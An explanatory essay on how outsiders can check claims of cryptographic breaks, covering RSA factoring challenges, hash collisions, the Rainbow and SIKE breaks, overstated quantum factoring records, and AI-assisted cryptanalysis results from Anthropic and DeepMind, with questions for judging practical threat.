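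A checked theorem may not show how much computation a method needs in practice, either. Aaronson lists among OpenAI's October results a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) in about *n*^(9/4) operations, where earlier methods needed about *n*^2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the method taught in school takes about 10^12 multiplications. The new exponent suggests 10^9, but that figure has to be multiplied by a constant that can't be worked out from the exponent. If the constant is more than 1,000, the school method is faster at this size. Anthropic's lattice attack is an example from codebreaking of the same gap between theoretical and practical speed.

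A checked proof also doesn't show how often the model that found it succeeds, because that depends on how many problems the model tried. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each of the 372 results answers one of them, the model solved about one in eleven, which is a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

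## Public demonstrations and challenge problems

Some claims about codebreaking need no expert reader or proof checker, because an answer can be very hard to find but easy to check.

The number 1,022,117 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up the list of primes takes 169 divisions, because the smaller factor, 1,009, is the 169th prime. Confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. The gap between finding and confirming widens quickly as numbers grow, yet a phone can still multiply the two primes behind a 2048-bit key in a fraction of a second.

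It doesn't matter who supplies the answer to a factoring challenge, or why. Even a company with a motive to deceive gains nothing by posting two wrong primes, because anyone with a computer could multiply them and see the error.

Forged signatures are also easy to check. If the claimant is given a message and a public key, anyone can test the signature that comes back. This test is useful because an attack on RSA can forge signatures without factoring the key, and an official who accepted only factors as evidence would miss it. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a practical technique against 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that the agents and the cryptographers working with them had cut the cost of forging signatures at that size and found a cheaper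 way to factor the keys.

### The RSA challenge numbers

In August 1977, the inventors of RSA published a coded message and a 129-digit number in a magazine and offered $100 to anyone who could read the message. They estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years with the methods of the day. The challenge was solved 17 years later, after about 600 volunteers contributed time on some 1,600 machines in 1993 and 1994. The estimate was wrong largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms, which is a reason to be wary of long extrapolations in either direction.

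RSA Laboratories, part of the company the inventors had founded, published a longer list of numbers in 1991 and later offered prizes of up to $200,000. It generated the primes on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so that even the company would not know the answers. This makes a leak by the company unlikely. The contest ended in 2007, but people have kept factoring the numbers. A team that factored RSA-768 in 2009 was too late for its $50,000 prize, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*.

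The names of the RSA numbers are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-768, which has 768 bits, is smaller than RSA-240, which has 240 decimal digits.

| Number | Bits | Factored | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | 1994 | About 1,600 machines, part-time, over six months |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | About 1,500 core-years for the main stage |
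| RSA-240 | 795 | 2019 | About 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | About 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU is a type of graphics chip that also runs AI models. Both units are rough. For example, RSA-240 took fewer core-years than the smaller RSA-768 because processors and software had improved. The team that factored RSA-250 spread the work over tens of thousands of machines, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Team member Nadia Heninger explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need regular records like this to decide how long keys should be.

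The next record came with an answer but no explanation of the method. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divided RSA-260. Hall pointed out the next day, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that one division confirms this. But Lu said only that he had used pencil and paper, presumably as a joke. Hall guessed that he had tried random primes until one worked, which can't be right because there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped factor RSA-250, told Hall he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation, so factoring it was feasible without any new idea.

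Thomé was right that it needed none. Lu published his method on 9 September, and kjfriedo summarised it for a Czech technology site in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the general number field sieve, the best published way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, and adapted free software, with help from Cognition's AI agents, to run on GPUs.

The sieve collects coincidences called relations. A simpler related method is enough to factor 1,649 by hand. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Both remainders are products of the small primes 2 and 5, and multiplying them gives 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 1,649 must divide 114² − 80², which is 34 × 194. It divides neither 34 nor 194, so it must share a factor with each. Those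 factors are 17 and 97. Lu's computation needed 8.3 billion distinct relations instead of two. Collecting them took more than three-quarters of the 4,900 GPU-days, and he valued all that computing at about $414,000.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) appeared sixteen days later. It gives both factors of the 270-digit number that people cited in November as a sign of what AI could do to encryption, and Weis writes that he found them with Claude. A reader can start checking by hand: the factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. A fraud could easily make the last digits match, so only the full multiplication confirms the factors, and a computer can do that almost instantly.

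Accounts of Claude's part differ. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) mentions only the coordination of computing capacity, but Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days. Neither account mentions a new algorithm, and the cost is consistent with an existing one. The standard formula for the sieve predicts about 2.6 times the work for a number 34 bits longer than RSA-260, and the reported figures differ by a factor of 2.2. A much faster method would probably have cost far less or factored a far larger number. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit key would take roughly 10^10 times the effort of RSA-260.

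Lu factored another number on the list, the 270-digit RSA-270, in November, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks the records.

Old challenges also lose their value as tests. Factoring RSA-155, a 512-bit number, was a world record in 1999. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a free program for GPUs, has since factored it in about 700 GPU-hours, using an older method than the number field sieve. Anyone who offers the factors of RSA-155 today as evidence of a new algorithm has to show that the algorithm needed less computation than that.

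### Two files with the same fingerprint

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, but with a good hash function nobody should be able to find two that do. Someone who finds such a pair, called a collision, can publish both files, and anyone can use a program that comes with most computers to check that the fingerprints match.

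In August 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented collisions for MD5, then one of the most widely used hash functions. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. MD5's fingerprints have 128 bits, so finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^64 attempts. Wang's team needed about an hour on a large IBM server. Their first pair didn't collide under the real MD5, because they had written MD5's starting values with the bytes in the wrong order. Other cryptographers noticed as soon as they computed the fingerprints, and the team quickly produced a pair that worked. Few people understood at that point how the attack found its collisions, but they could confirm that MD5 was broken by computing the fingerprints themselves.

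SHA-1 took much longer to break. Its fingerprints have 160 bits, so brute force should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that would take 2^69, and within months Wang reported an improvement to about 2^63. Both required more computation than anyone could manage. In 2009 another group claimed an attack that would take 2^52, then withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in its estimate.

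Cryptographers published some evidence before they had a full SHA-1 collision. They found collisions for versions with fewer rounds and gradually raised the number of rounds. In 2015 Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin attacked all the rounds in about ten days on 64 GPUs, although the attack worked only if the attacker could choose the starting values. In February 2017 Stevens and colleagues at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics, and Google released two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The search took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, which they put at 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single GPU.

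The 2005 estimate had therefore been about right for twelve years before anyone demonstrated it. An official who refused to act without a collision would have left SHA-1 in use that whole time. NIST instead told US agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two attacks on candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition needed so little computing power that they could be demonstrated immediately. Rainbow was one of three remaining finalists for a signature standard when Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022). For the smallest version in Rainbow's second-round submission, his program recovered the private key from a public key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. It could not break the larger versions, though the attack weakened them too. Beullens released the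 code, so Rainbow's designers could test it on their own keys.

SIKE was broken even faster. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a hidden path between two elliptic curves, which is a different problem from the discrete logarithm that protects P-256. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept it in the competition for further study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), along with a program that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of a server processor that was several years old. That version was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. The program also solved Microsoft's $50,000 challenge in about six minutes.

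The attack on SIKE drew on a 1997 theorem about more complicated relatives of elliptic curves, and many cryptographers would have needed weeks to learn the mathematics. But they could run the program before reading the proof. The original code needed commercial software, so within days other researchers rewrote it for a free system and made it faster. Chen's 2024 lattice algorithm was similarly hard to follow, but no machine existed that could run it.

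### When the answer is missing

In March 2021 the German mathematician Claus Schnorr, who had invented a well-known signature scheme, posted a paper on factoring whose abstract ended by claiming that it "destroys the RSA cryptosystem". Schnorr looked for relations like the ones above by searching for short vectors in a lattice. He claimed the method could factor an 800-bit number in 84 billion arithmetic operations.

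"Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms", a 2021 paper by Claus Schnorr, claimed to factor 800-bit numbers in about 84 billion arithmetic operations. A laptop could do that many in minutes, or perhaps an hour if the numbers are long. The record at the time was the 829-bit RSA-250, which had taken 2,700 core-years. If Schnorr was right, he could have broken the record in an afternoon and settled the question, but the paper contained no such factors. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at CWI, published a program to test the method and found far too few useful relations for it to compete with existing ones. His test didn't rule out a better version of the idea, but anyone who thought he had misread the paper could correct the program and run it again.

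In November 2023, Ed Gerck, a physicist and entrepreneur, claimed to have broken RSA-2048 with quantum computations on a mobile phone or an ordinary desktop computer. A 2048-bit challenge number had been public for more than twenty years. Gerck could have convinced cryptographers by posting one of its two 309-digit prime factors, but he didn't. He couldn't plausibly have withheld it to protect the public, since the factors of a challenge number don't decrypt anyone's messages or reveal the method used to find them.

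The less an attack is supposed to cost, the more a missing answer counts against the claim. If someone who could break a key on a phone would post the factors 95 times in 100, the absence of factors divides the odds that the claim is true by about 20. The Wang team's 2005 attack on SHA-1 would have cost more than anyone was willing to spend, so the lack of a collision was almost no evidence about whether the attack worked. The reported attack on 256-bit elliptic curves could cost $100 million per key, which makes it more like the SHA-1 attack than Gerck's claimed attack on a phone.

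### Small numbers in large headlines

A genuine demonstration can still mislead, usually because the problem was too small. In December 2022, Bao Yan and colleagues combined Schnorr's method with a quantum computer to factor an 11-bit number with 3 qubits, a 26-bit number with 5 and a 48-bit number with 10 (*Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*). They estimated that 372 qubits would be enough for RSA-2048, using a formula for how many qubits larger numbers should need. Machines of about that size already existed, and the estimate made headlines.

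The 48-bit number was 261,980,999,226,229, which is 15,538,213 × 16,860,433. An ordinary laptop can find those factors in well under a second by trying every possible divisor, so success at this size is no evidence that the quantum computer helped. In a blog post, Aaronson picked out the paper's acknowledgement that the method might give no quantum speed-up as the sentence that mattered.

Yan and colleagues had extrapolated from 48-bit numbers to 2,048-bit ones. Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosri of Google wrote their own version of the method and tested it on numbers larger than 48 bits. They assumed a quantum computer that did its part perfectly, but the method still factored numbers only up to about 70 bits. For random numbers of 80 bits and more, it did not find enough relations to factor them.

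Relations become scarce because large numbers seldom split entirely into small primes. About 31% of numbers around a million have no prime factor above 1,000. Around 10^12 the share is about 0.5%, and around 10^30 about 3 in 100 billion. A method that depends on finding such numbers can therefore work easily on a small problem but be impractical on a large one. It can use larger primes, but then it needs more relations, and balancing the two makes factoring algorithms hard to design. A program that is only guessing will also often get small problems right.

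In 2024, a team at Shanghai University factored smaller numbers, of at most 22 bits, on a quantum computer from the Canadian company D-Wave. D-Wave's machines search for the best solution to an optimisation problem and can't run Shor's algorithm. By October there were headlines about Chinese scientists breaking military-grade encryption. A person with a calculator could factor a 22-bit number in an afternoon, because one of its two factors must be below 2,048 and there are only 309 primes to try.

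In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus made fun of quantum factoring records. They trained the dog to bark three times, which gave a correct factor of both 15 and 21. With the home computer, a 1981 model, they replicated a more impressive-sounding record, in which researchers had used a D-Wave machine to factor a 2,048-bit number. Those researchers had chosen two almost identical primes, so the factors were easy to find from the number's square root. The number 1,022,117 has the same weakness. Its square root is just under 1,011, and 1,011² exceeds it by 4, or 2², so the factors are 1,011 − 2 and 1,011 + 2, and there is no need to search for them by trying up to 169 primes.

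Experimenters who already know a number's factors can use them to simplify the quantum computation until almost no computation remains. In *Oversimplifying quantum factoring* (2013), John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo demonstrated this by "factoring" RSA-768 and a 20,000-bit number with coin flips. In September 2026 Cook wrote that quantum computers still could not factor 21 without some kind of cheating.

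A large number can also make a factoring result look harder than it was. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported the factoring of a 307-digit number, about as long as a 1,024-bit key. But the number was a factor of 2^1039 − 1, and a variant of the sieve exploits that special form. Factoring it was roughly ten times easier than factoring RSA-768, which has only 232 digits but was not factored until two years later. A false alarm in 2015 concerned a key with a 4,096-bit number that did have a small factor. *About the supposed factoring of a 4096 bit RSA key* (2015) disputed the story. The key was a damaged copy of a real one, stored on a public server and never used by the owner. Damage generally turns an RSA number into an ordinary number that is easy to start factoring.

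### The seeds of the NIST curves

Outsiders can also recompute evidence other than factors and collisions. In October 2026 a claim about the history of a standard turned out to be just as easy to check. P-256 and several other elliptic curves come from a standard that the US government adopted in 2000. The NSA supplied a 160-bit number, or seed, for each curve, and a hash of the seed determined the curve's equation. The hash prevented the NSA from choosing an equation directly, but the agency never explained the seeds. Some people suspected that it had tried a great many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

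An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds were hashes of a joke phrase, and in 2023 Valsorda announced a bounty for finding it. People searched without success. Anthropic (2026) then announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had found a different origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from a computer's clock.

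Valsorda reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anyone who starts the same generator in the same state should get the published seeds. Coincidence is implausible, because even if Claude had tried a billion starting points, the chance of matching one 160-bit seed by luck would be less than 1 in 10^39.

The recomputation establishes where the seeds came from. Anthropic also concluded that a backdoor is now much less plausible, which is reasonable but goes beyond that result, because the NSA could in principle have run the generator repeatedly and kept only the curves it liked. The origin of the seeds also doesn't show whether 256-bit curves share some mathematical weakness that the NSA didn't know about when it made them.

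### A fair test

A claimant who wants to persuade outsiders should let somebody else choose the problem, because the claimant might pick an easy one, perhaps without meaning to. The chooser should pick it at random and discard the answer, as RSA Laboratories did. Several problems are better than one, because outsiders can't tell from a single success how many attempts failed. Gutmann and Neuhaus recommend this for quantum factoring, and would also bar experimenters from first simplifying the number on an ordinary computer.

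The challenge problem should be as large as the ones in real use. Some attacks need too much computation for that, and others need a machine that doesn't exist yet. In either case, the claimant can attack a series of smaller problems and state in advance how much computation each should take. The problems should cover a wide range of sizes, which three problems between 11 and 48 bits do not. If the predictions hold across that range, the method probably works as described, although it may still fail on larger problems.

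A full account of the cost includes failed runs, any work that ordinary computers did to prepare the problem, and computing time that the claimant got for free. Lu ran his factorisation on spare capacity but still reported what it would have cost at market prices, which others would need to know to judge the threat. For a claim about AI, the account should list what the people did and what the model did, since the factors of RSA-896 would be the same either way.

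Finally, others should be able to run the code. Public code let researchers confirm the attack on SIKE in days, and let Khattar and Yosri's readers see where Yan's method stopped working. A laboratory that must keep its method secret can't meet this condition, but it can still solve a problem that others have set.

Suitable problems exist even for the weakness that governments confirmed in December 2026. In 1997 the company Certicom published a series of elliptic-curve challenges from 79 to 359 bits, and people solved the 109-bit ones in 2002 and 2004. If the rumoured drop from 128 bits of security to 85 is real, and the exponent falls in the same proportion for smaller curves, solving the 191-bit challenge would take about 2^63 operations instead of about 2^95. That is roughly as many steps as the 2017 search for a SHA-1 collision took, though each step on an elliptic curve takes more computation.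 A solution would fit on one line, and anyone could check it.

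## From a valid result to a practical threat

An official who knows that a theorem about codebreaking is correct still doesn't know whether to act on it. Someone has to work out how much computation and memory the attack needs at the key sizes people use, what machine could run it, and which systems it exposes. That work can start before anyone has finished checking the proof. When Anthropic released its lattice papers on 30 November 2026, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs, but cryptographers could already say that the attack endangered nobody even if the proofs were right, and that a mistake in them would only make the attack weaker.

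### The pattern that Anthropic's attack exploits

ML-KEM hides its secret in noisy linear equations. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has 512 secret numbers, so 512 ordinary equations would need a table of 262,144 coefficients. To save space, ML-KEM builds the table from four square blocks, each 256 numbers wide. Within a block, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the number that falls off the end moves to the front with its sign reversed. One row therefore determines the whole block, so four rows, or 1,024 numbers, are enough for the whole table.

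The width of a block is called the degree, *n*, and the number of blocks along each side is the rank, *k*. Lattices with this pattern are called structured. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore it and treat a structured lattice like any other.

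Cryptographers were already arguing about this risk. In June, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputed the reasoning of someone who thought ML-KEM was safe to use alone. That person had argued that no known attack used the structure to beat generic methods "at these parameters", which was still true after Anthropic's release. But they were also reassured by an asymptotic proof about the problem behind ML-KEM. The proof shows that solving random cases is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of a related lattice problem, but it doesn't show that either is hard. Someone reassured by an asymptotic proof should also be at least a little worried by an asymptotic attack.

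### What "quasi-polynomial" means at real sizes

The number of steps in a polynomial-time algorithm grows as a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. In an exponential-time algorithm, it grows much faster, like 2^*n*. Anthropic's quantum algorithm falls between the two. For a fixed rank, its number of steps is *n* raised to some multiple of log *n*, which is called quasi-polynomial. The exponent grows so slowly that the algorithm takes fewer steps than any exponential-time one if *n* is large enough.

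How large *n* must be before the new attack is faster depends on the multiple of log *n* in its exponent. The table compares two invented attacks. The older one takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes *n*^(20 log *n*), with logarithms to base 2.

| Degree *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 |
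| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 |

The new attack becomes the faster of the two when *n* is a little over 6,000, where both need about 2^3200 steps. On a lattice of degree 65,536 it is faster by an enormous factor, but nobody could run either attack at any size in the table.

A larger *n* would favour the new attack, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so *k* rises while *n* stays at 256. In the three versions of ML-KEM, *k* is 2, 3 and 4. Extra blocks make Anthropic's attack slower, because its exponent also grows with a power of *k*. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST selected, uses degrees of 512 and 1,024, which are still far too small for the attack to give an advantage.

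The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on assumptions that favour the attacker. Making the attack a billion times faster would reduce 2^1000 to about 2^970. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the number of operations, so the figure may be off, but it would have to be too high by hundreds of powers of two for the attack to be practical.

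For comparison, Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design for factoring a 2048-bit RSA key needs about 2^31 of its most resource-intensive quantum operations. This is why the review group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who delayed the move because of Anthropic's attack would keep using systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

### Two weeks of review

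The reviewers had the drafts for two weeks before publication. That was too short to referee four papers properly, and the group called its assessment initial, but they had time to analyze the attack using the standards' actual parameters. Their estimate of the resources it would need therefore came out on the same day as the papers. After Chen's 2024 paper, by contrast, cryptographers had to work out in public whether his attack applied to the standards.

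Aaronson could not understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper as soon as rumours began, given that it posed no imminent threat. He has a point, since silence let people imagine something worse. But a paper announcing fast quantum algorithms for the lattices behind NIST's standards would probably also have alarmed people if nobody had been ready to explain what resources an attack would require. A short statement that the work concerned lattices and did not endanger any system in use might have calmed people without cutting the review short.

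Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The reviewers counted this as meaningful evidence for their security. They asked laboratories to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each, because without knowing the effort, it is hard to tell whether a system is strong or nobody tried very hard to break it.

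### How far the attack might improve

Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic's own tests convinced the company that the method would never endanger real systems. The review group was more cautious, expecting someone to improve the attack soon and leaving open whether improvements would ever make the standards easier to break. The group's position seems better, because two weeks of failing to improve a new method is weak evidence about what others will do with it in ten years.

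Aaronson was more worried. He accepted that bad constants made the algorithm impractical, but wrote that "constants can be and very often are improved". Reducing a constant that multiplies the whole running time helps little here, as the billionfold speed-up showed, but reducing one in the exponent can make a huge difference. In the invented example, replacing 20 with 10 cuts the running time at degree 256 from 2^1280 to 2^640, and the attack would match the older one if the constant fell to 2.

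Later work can lower the exponent in an algorithm's running time. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first fast method that always proves whether a number is prime without relying on chance or an unproved assumption. The time they could guarantee grew as roughly the twelfth power of the number of digits, and within a few years other mathematicians had brought the power down to six. For a 2048-bit number, that lowers the limit from about 2^132 steps to 2^66. Programmers still test large numbers with other, much faster methods. The lattice attack would need more than one improvement on that scale to rival the attacks that cryptographers already know.

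The hybrids that reassured Aaronson would not help much against an improved version of this attack. According to Martin, about 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older algorithm. A quantum computer able to run the attack could probably break the older algorithm too, so both algorithms in the pair would have to resist quantum computers. NIST has picked a suitable second algorithm, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

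Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. ML-KEM-512 has a public key of 800 bytes, while the smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative, has one of 9,616 bytes. The review group wanted NIST to standardise more varied systems "even at some cost in efficiency", though it didn't call for replacing the current standards. It told new adopters to choose the highest security level their application can support and to design systems that allow a cipher to be replaced quickly. Ryan recommended that those already using the standards do nothing yet, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater danger than the attack.

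### A hypothetical attack on a 256-bit curve

Lattices are an easy case because nobody could afford the attack. An attack that a few organisations could afford is harder to judge. Nobody has published such an attack, so the example here is hypothetical, though the rumour that Cook relayed has the same form.

A 256-bit elliptic curve has about 2^256 points. The best published attack that runs on ordinary computers works on any group of that size. It jumps from point to point in a way that looks random until two routes reach the same point, which reveals the secret number. As in the birthday problem, a collision becomes likely after about the square root of the number of points, or 2^128 steps. If someone found an attack whose number of steps grew as the cube root instead, it would take about 2^85 steps.

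An attack that takes 2^128 steps is out of reach for a rich state as well as for a criminal. Cook compares the energy needed with the energy to boil all the water on Earth. For 2^85 steps, he estimates that the energy to recover one key would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A rich state could pay that, but it would also need a vast amount of hardware. The Bitcoin miners of 2019 would together have needed a week or two to compute 2^85 hashes, and a step on an elliptic curve takes much more work than a hash.

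The state would have to choose its targets. It might want the key that a rival uses to sign military software, since one success would let it forge updates until somebody noticed. It could not read everyone's web traffic, because most connections use a fresh key and each key would need its own attack.

Criminals would need a key that protects more money than the attack costs, and someone to lend them the computing power. Some bitcoin holdings are large enough to tempt them. Justin Drake, a Bitcoin security researcher, told people with less than $10 million in assets that they didn't need to act, which suggested to Cook that Drake had estimated a similar cost for the attack.

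The square-root attack needs little memory, but the hypothetical attack might need much more. If it had to store 64 bytes for every step, it would need about 2.5 × 10^27 bytes, far more than all the storage in the world. On the other hand, recovering the first key might make later ones easier to recover. With the square-root attack, recovering 100 keys on the same curve takes only about ten times as much computation as recovering one. If the hypothetical attack shared that property, an attacker who could recover one key for $100 million could recover 100 for $1 billion.

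Moving to a 384-bit curve would bring the cost of this attack back up to 2^128 steps.

### Cheap attacks on keys in daily use

An attack can be mathematically valid without threatening any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's researchers used a Claude model to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on AES with some of its rounds removed. Neither finding affected any production system.

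The weak device keys of 2012 were the opposite case. The researchers needed only Euclid's method, which is more than 2,000 years old, for finding the largest number that divides two others. Suppose one router has the public number 3,233 and another has 4,331. Subtracting the smaller from the larger gives 1,098. Dividing 3,233 by 1,098 leaves a remainder of 1,037, and dividing 1,098 by 1,037 leaves 61, which divides 1,037 exactly. So 61 is a factor of both public numbers, and the other factors are 53 and 71.

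This method works just as well on numbers with hundreds of digits. In *Factoring 1024-bit RSA*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) compared their result with the factoring records of the day. RSA-768 had taken two years, whereas they had factored a 1024-bit number in an hour and a half with $5 of rented computing time. The method finds only keys that share a prime with another key in the collection, so they could not have chosen which key to factor. That limit may not matter to a criminal who wants to take over routers, no matter whose they are.

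The 2017 flaw in Infineon's chips, known as ROCA, let attackers choose which keys to attack. The chips used a formula to generate primes faster, so each prime left one of a fairly small set of remainders when divided by a certain known number. An attacker could try the possible remainders and recover the rest of the prime with a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996. Matúš Nemec and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 140 core-years, or tens of thousands of dollars of rented computing. They could also tell almost instantly from a public key whether it was vulnerable.

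Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flawed chips. In November 2017, the government suspended the cards' certificates until holders updated them. Mathematicians had learned very little about factoring in general, and 2048-bit keys from other sources were as strong as before. But the threat to anyone holding one of those cards was far more serious than anything in Anthropic's lattice papers.

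### DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

The attack in Google DeepMind's November 2026 results is affordable, but it works only under conditions that few systems should meet.

The attack forges signatures without finding the private key. In the plainest form of RSA, anyone can multiply a signature on 6 by a signature on 35 to get a valid signature on 210. Someone who can get a device to sign enough chosen numbers can therefore combine the resulting signatures into one the device never issued. In September another team had done this against a real hardware security module, a protected device that stores keys and signs on request. That experiment took five months and 1,380 core-years of computation.

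Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that DeepMind's two agents repeated the computation in under four days, using 391 core-years. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments without a person debugging anything by hand. They used a software imitation of the signing device, and most of the gain came from better code and organisation. The result is impressive as engineering, but worrying because defenders may have less time between the publication of an attack and a working version.

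At an assumed price of two cents per core-hour, the 391 core-years of computing for the forgery would cost about $69,000. Factoring the same key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, or at least $88 million. A criminal gang could afford the forgery, but the signing device must first answer about four billion requests. At 1,000 signatures a second, that would take 46 days of constant work, which the owner might well notice.

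The device must also sign data in a form the attacker controls. Many systems add fixed padding before signing, and the attack works against one common type only if the attacker controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes. If the device computes the hash of each message itself, the attack doesn't apply. For shorter hashes, DeepMind estimated that its new method is about 1,600 times better than the old one, but it has not run the method on keys of realistic size.

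A second DeepMind paper proposes a way to factor many 1024-bit keys with less computation. The preparation would take about as much computation as breaking one key, and each key after that would take about a thirtieth as much. Breaking a hundred keys would then take little more computation than breaking four does now. Nobody has implemented the algorithm, so the saving is only an estimate from a mathematical model.

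NIST has long forbidden new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows systems to verify old ones. The systems most at risk are those that accept 1,024-bit signatures while a device still signs with the same key. Kovacs reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, which is right for ordinary use. However, TechSpot noted that the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

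### Questions for a threat estimate

An official can put these questions to whoever has examined an attack. Only the last calls for a forecast.

1. **How many operations does the attack need at the key sizes in use, and what would they cost?** A formula for how the cost grows is not an answer.
2. **How much memory does it need?** An attack with an affordable number of steps may still need more storage than exists.
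3. **Does the necessary machine exist?** If not, the main danger for now is to secrets that an adversary can record and decrypt later.
4. **What must the attacker get from the victim?** A public key is easy to obtain, but four billion signatures are not.
5. **Which systems meet those conditions, and what do they protect?** The answer may be one manufacturer's chips, or nothing at all.
6. **Does breaking one key make the next one cheaper?** If it does, the price of a single key overstates the cost of a large campaign.
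7. **How much would the attack have to improve to become practical, and how long would replacing the cipher take?** If the replacement would take ten years, a threat that might arrive in eight is already urgent.

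## Proving a result that must stay secret

Whoever found an attack is best placed to answer those questions but may have good reason to refuse, because publishing a usable attack gives it to criminals and spies before anyone can replace the vulnerable systems. If the finder withholds it, everyone else has to take the claim on trust, as most people had to in December 2026. Cryptographers have several ways to let outsiders check part of a claim without seeing the method.

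### Publishing a fingerprint

A commitment lets someone prove later what they knew on a certain date. The author first publishes only a hash of a text, which is a short fingerprint computed from it. When the author later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The author can't substitute a different text without finding one with the same hash. Nobody should trust a commitment made with MD5, because Wang's team learned to create different texts with the same MD5 hash. An author could prepare two such texts and later release whichever one suited them.

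In late November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted on X a hash of the title of Anthropic's forthcoming lattice paper. Before he revealed the title, Michael DeBono worked it out with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, by guessing plausible titles until one had the right hash. Aaronson wrote that DeBono had managed to "decrypt" the title, but nobody can reverse a good hash function.

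The title has sixteen words and begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices". Titles in this field draw on a small vocabulary, so this one is easier to guess than its length suggests. If a guesser splits the title into ten phrases and thinks of ten candidates for each, there are 10^10 combinations, which a single graphics chip can hash in seconds.

Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding random data to the title before hashing it. With 128 random bits at the end, even someone who guessed the title correctly would have had to try up to 2^128 endings to confirm it. He would later have published both the title and the random bits. Short texts need this protection most, since anyone could recover a text like "P-256" from its bare hash by trying the names of a few dozen ciphers.

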